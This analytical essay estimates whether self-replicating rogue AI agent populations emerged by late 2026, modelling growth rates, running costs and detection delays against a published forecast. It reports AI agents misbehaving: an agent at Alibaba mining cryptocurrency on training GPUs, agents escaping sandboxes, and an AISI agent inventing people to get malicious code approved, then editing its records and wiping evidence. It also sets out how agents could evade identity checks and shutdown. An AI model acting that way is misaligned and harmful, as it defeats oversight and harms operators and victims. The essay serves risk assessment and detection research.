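In the third case, researchers detected a sign but at first misread it. The researchers, who were affiliated with Alibaba, were training an agent when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. According to their account, which became widely known in early 2026, they first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with their records of the agent's actions and found that the agent had opened a connection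 to an outside machine and used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Their account does not include the dates needed to calculate the delay.

The Alibaba researchers could work out what had happened because they had both the firewall's alerts and the agent's records. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence was split between the victim and OpenAI. If agents ran on rented or hijacked machines, a third company might hold the payment records, and there might be no record of what the agents did.

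None of these cases measures how long it takes to recognise a growing population. The agents at OpenAI and Alibaba were in test or training environments, and investigators only had to explain an incident, not establish that the number of agents was rising. To measure growth, they would need at least two counts taken at different times. If the first count found only a tenth of the instances and a better search found a larger share the second time, the count could rise even while the population was shrinking.

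The known delays are also probably shorter than typical ones, because they include only cases that someone discovered. If an agent gained access to a website in June and nobody has noticed yet, that case doesn't appear in any timeline.

Even so, the delays give a rough idea of the recognition time in the formula. In nine days, the delay in the Hugging Face case, a population that doubles every ten days would grow by 87% and one that doubles every 39 days by 17%. In 60 days, which is within the range for the Medicare case, the first would grow 64-fold and the second almost threefold. A population that doubles daily could grow 512-fold in nine days, so its size at discovery would depend mostly on how many machines it could find.

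## What growth have published scenarios predicted, and what has happened?

Few forecasts of rogue populations are precise enough to test. One exception is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), in which the first rogue agents appear in mid-2026, after the release of a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Their population reaches about 100,000 instances by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The timeline branches off from AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company builds increasingly capable models.

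### How fast the scenario's population grows

The doubling time in the first months depends on how many agents people release at the start. Growing from one agent on 1 July to 100,000 on 1 November takes 16.6 doublings in 123 days, or one every 7.4 days. Starting with 1,000 agents takes only 6.6 doublings, or one every 18.5 days. In the table, "early 2027" means 1 April and "mid-2027" means 1 July.

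| Period | Growth in instances | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2026 | 1 to 100,000 | 7.4 days |
| July to November 2026 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 18.5 days |
| November 2026 to April 2027 | 100,000 to 1 million | 45 days |
| April to July 2027 | 1 million to 1.7 million | about 4 months |

If people kept releasing agents, the agents could copy themselves even more slowly and still reach 100,000 by November. With 100 new releases a day from July, copying would need to double their number only every 26 days.

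In the scenario, growth slows in 2027, long before the population nears its ceiling. If the ceiling were three million agents, a population of 100,000 would still grow at 97% of its unconstrained rate under the logistic equation. At the 7.4-day rate, it would pass a million around the end of November 2026, four months earlier than in the scenario. Something other than the ceiling must therefore slow growth, presumably government countermeasures.

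### What the scenario assumes

About 70% of the instances exist to earn money, legally or illegally. Many start with cryptocurrency from the people who released them, and they spend most of their income on more computing power. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare with help from states, and the remaining 10% have other aims, some destructive.

With the earlier example's rent of $48 a day and reserve of $672, a population that doubles every 7.4 days and loses no instances must earn about $111 per instance per day. At 100,000 instances, that is $11 million a day, roughly a quarter of the average daily internet-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024. If the population doubles every 18.5 days instead, it must earn $73 per instance per day.

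Governments in the scenario set up teams to find the agents, but they can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they start with the most harmful ones. In early 2027 they also impose strict identity checks on cloud customers. The agents get round many of these by hacking, by paying or deceiving people, and by using stolen or invented identities. One hosting company discovers Agent-2 running on its machines and sells the model's weights instead of telling the authorities, who would probably confiscate them without compensation.

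These assumptions about shutdowns favor the agents. Many of the agents break the law, so their victims would complain. In 2019, hosts took 8.4 days on average to remove malware sites. If they removed agents as quickly, each instance would have to earn about $190 a day, instead of $111, to keep the population doubling every 7.4 days.

The parent scenario, AI 2027, has so far been close in its forecast of the world's AI hardware. Its *Compute Forecast* predicted that the stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in April 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation then.

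But agents can use only the chips that someone will rent to them. At four agents per chip, 100,000 agents need 25,000 chips, five times the rough estimate of how many were available for short-term rental. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry, so everyone else's share is shrinking. Of the scenario's assumptions, the supply of rentable chips seems to fit conditions in 2026 least well.

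A reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, apparently by Ånestrand, explains why the population stops at a few million. Most of the agents switch to Agent-2 after its weights leak in early 2027, and Agent-2 is too large for them to run more instances than that. This argument is stronger if fewer agents share a server. If each of three million instances needed eight H100s to itself, they would use 24 million H100s, about half of the world total that *Compute Forecast* implies for April 2027. If 17 agents shared eight chips, as in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, they would use 1.4 million, or less than 3%.

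### Scenarios with faster growth

Other scenarios have rogue AI spreading much faster, mostly because they leave out one of these limits. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, passes identity checks easily and uses a single flaw in the Linux operating system to take over a billion devices. It eliminates humanity within a month. Going from one device to a billion takes 30 doublings, so the number would have to double at least once a day. Ordinary computer worms have spread faster than that, but most real devices, unlike those in the scenario, don't have enough computing power to be useful to Clippy.

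The AI in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* avoids a shortage of computing power by doing most of its self-improvement on its developer's computers, though copies also escape unnoticed. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI escapes from Google DeepMind, which announces the escape. Within days the AI contacts the US president with demands, which may include more computing power.

*AI and Leviathan* is closer to Ånestrand's timeline. Its rogue agents are fairly weak, and governments respond to them by nationalising computing and telecommunications infrastructure, while online platforms begin checking that their users are human. Because the scenario includes a public reaction, the absence of any is evidence against it, though not against scenarios in which the escape stays secret.

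### What happened in 2026

Some of Ånestrand's conditions were met roughly on time. He expected the first model able to copy itself across cloud servers in early 2026 and an open-weight equivalent about six months later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, installed working copies of another model in 81% of Palisade's runs, excluding refusals. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is close to the gap he expected.

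The predicted population doesn't seem to have appeared. On 9 October 2026 Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical, and on 31 October Bonifacic wrote about self-replicating AI as a future that Anthropic thought was close. In the scenario, nearly 100,000 instances were running by then, governments had teams hunting them, and the public had already panicked briefly. A smaller case could have come to light since October, but nothing on that scale was publicly known by the forecast's date. Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet can't be checked yet, because the 6 to 12 months he gave end between March and September 2027.

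News reports about rogue agents in 2026 often mixed together events that provide very different evidence about growth. Palisade's chain of copies, the Toronto worm and Anthropic's work with household devices were controlled experiments, in which researchers supplied the machines and the weaknesses. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, Anthropic compared AI worms to the coding agents of 2024, which showed "signs of life", and advised preparing for a world where such worms are here to stay. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in the same article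 that the possibility was reasonable to consider but nobody yet knew how likely it was.

In other cases, agents went beyond their task while running on computers that a company or institute controlled. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says that, of the incidents known by early August, only the Hugging Face attack involved agents breaking out. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had mistakenly given internet access to other agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI had deliberately given its agents access. One of AISI's agents invented several people to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone warned that the code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

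That skill is worrying because identity checks are supposed to limit growth. But the agents didn't have to pay for their computers or find new ones, and the people running the tests could stop them. In the Hugging Face case, The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes hundreds of agents dividing up work and sharing discoveries. OpenAI had started all of them, so the incident is better evidence of recruitment than of copying.

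People also run campaigns with agents, as with Skynet. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a swarm of open-source agents that stole 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region. He counts it among the cases that are not rogue AI, which suggests that people directed the swarm. Ånestrand's broader definition also covers agents that still follow instructions and send money to their owners, provided that nobody can control them any longer. Some criminal campaigns might therefore count toward his total. Even so, stealing 2,500 records doesn't take many agents, and Symantec published no count of Skynet's instances.

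The remaining category is an independent population that pays for or steals its own hardware and replaces lost instances. No case had been publicly confirmed by the end of October.

### What the missing population shows

This lack of reports is stronger evidence against such a population if people were likely to notice one. Suppose that someone in June 2026 saw a 20% chance that one would exist by October. Hearing nothing would lower that estimate to about 2% if people had a 90% chance of noticing the population, but only to about 15% if they had a 30% chance.

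A population of 100,000 belongs in the first group. It would fill thousands of rented servers and need millions of dollars a day, and Ånestrand expects both governments and the public to know about it. A young or slow-growing population belongs in the second group. One that started with a single instance on 1 July would have had about nine instances at the end of October if it doubled every 39 days, about 70 if it doubled every 20 days, and about 4,700 if it doubled every ten.

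If the signs become recognisable only at 10,000 instances, the lack of reports up to the end of October is evidence mainly against populations that had doubled at least every nine days since July. If recognition takes another 60 days, it is evidence only against those that doubled at least every five days or so. A population that started in September could have grown faster than this and still gone unnoticed.

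### Why there may be no population to find

Agents may have no motive to set one up. An expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* said that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and that the agents in the Hugging Face case had in many ways done what people told them to. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a test has no obvious reason to keep renting servers once the test is over.

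But an agent doesn't need to value its own survival to escape its developer's control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent bending the rules to reach a goal could arrange to run on outside hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off. People can also give an agent the motive, as they do in Ånestrand's scenario. A lack of motive may explain why test agents have not set up on their own, but it doesn't explain well why no deliberately released agents have grown into a large population, since one person with an open-weight model could instruct them to spread.

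Low earnings explain that better, since even the best agents are only near break-even on paper. Starting money only delays the problem, as it did for the fleet without income in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation. Several real populations could have died out the same way and left little except closed accounts. This explanation doesn't apply to agents on stolen hardware.

Hosts may also have stopped populations early without knowing it. If a young population has only two accounts and a host closes both for abuse, the population ends, but the host would record only two accounts closed for abuse. Even if hosts make no special effort, a population that starts with one instance can easily die out by chance. But chance can explain only a few failures. If many people released agents and all of them failed, the agents must also have earned too little or lost machines too quickly.

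Finally, rogue populations may have grown without anyone noticing. In October 2026 Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reported that Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers, had found a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud. The agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use, and had probed protected systems belonging to a map service. Swarmchasers thought there were probably "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". They may be right, but Tencent confirmed that this fleet came from evaluations of other companies' models, so an undiscovered fleet isn't necessarily acting independently.

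Still, it is striking that outsiders found the fleet. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Fortune (2026) also reports that agents in AISI's tests wiped evidence of what they had done. Failure to detect rogue agents is as good an explanation as any for the apparent absence of a population of a few dozen. It is a much weaker explanation for the absence of Ånestrand's 100,000, which probably has more to do with low earnings and a shortage of chips to rent.

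### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, and researchers could check most of the predictions without releasing anything.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No motive | In closed tests, agents copy themselves when told to but not when given other long tasks | Agents regularly set up copies to finish ordinary tasks |
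| Too little income | Authorised agents with real clients and capped budgets lose money over several months | The same agents earn well above their costs without help |
| Stopped early | Closed accounts at several hosts contain the same instructions to copy | Hosts review past closures and find no such instructions |
| Not noticed | A careful search finds small populations that nobody had reported | A large random search finds none |

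The income trial would be the most informative for agents that rent their machines. It would have to run for months, because one good week is weak evidence of average earnings, and the testers would have to count every hour of human help as a cost. The trial's agents would have a human sponsor, which may help them find clients more easily than anonymous agents could. A profit would therefore not prove that a rogue population could grow, though a steady loss would be fairly good evidence that it couldn't.

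A search could put an upper limit on how many rogue agents have gone unnoticed. If investigators checked 3,000 randomly chosen GPUs at a provider and found no rogue agents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one GPU in 1,000 was running them. Nebius has about 88,000 GPUs by the earlier rough estimate, so up to 88 of its GPUs could still be running rogue agents, or about 350 agents at four per GPU. The investigators would need to be able to recognise a rogue agent and to inspect what was running on 3,000 GPUs, nearly all of them rented by legitimate customers.
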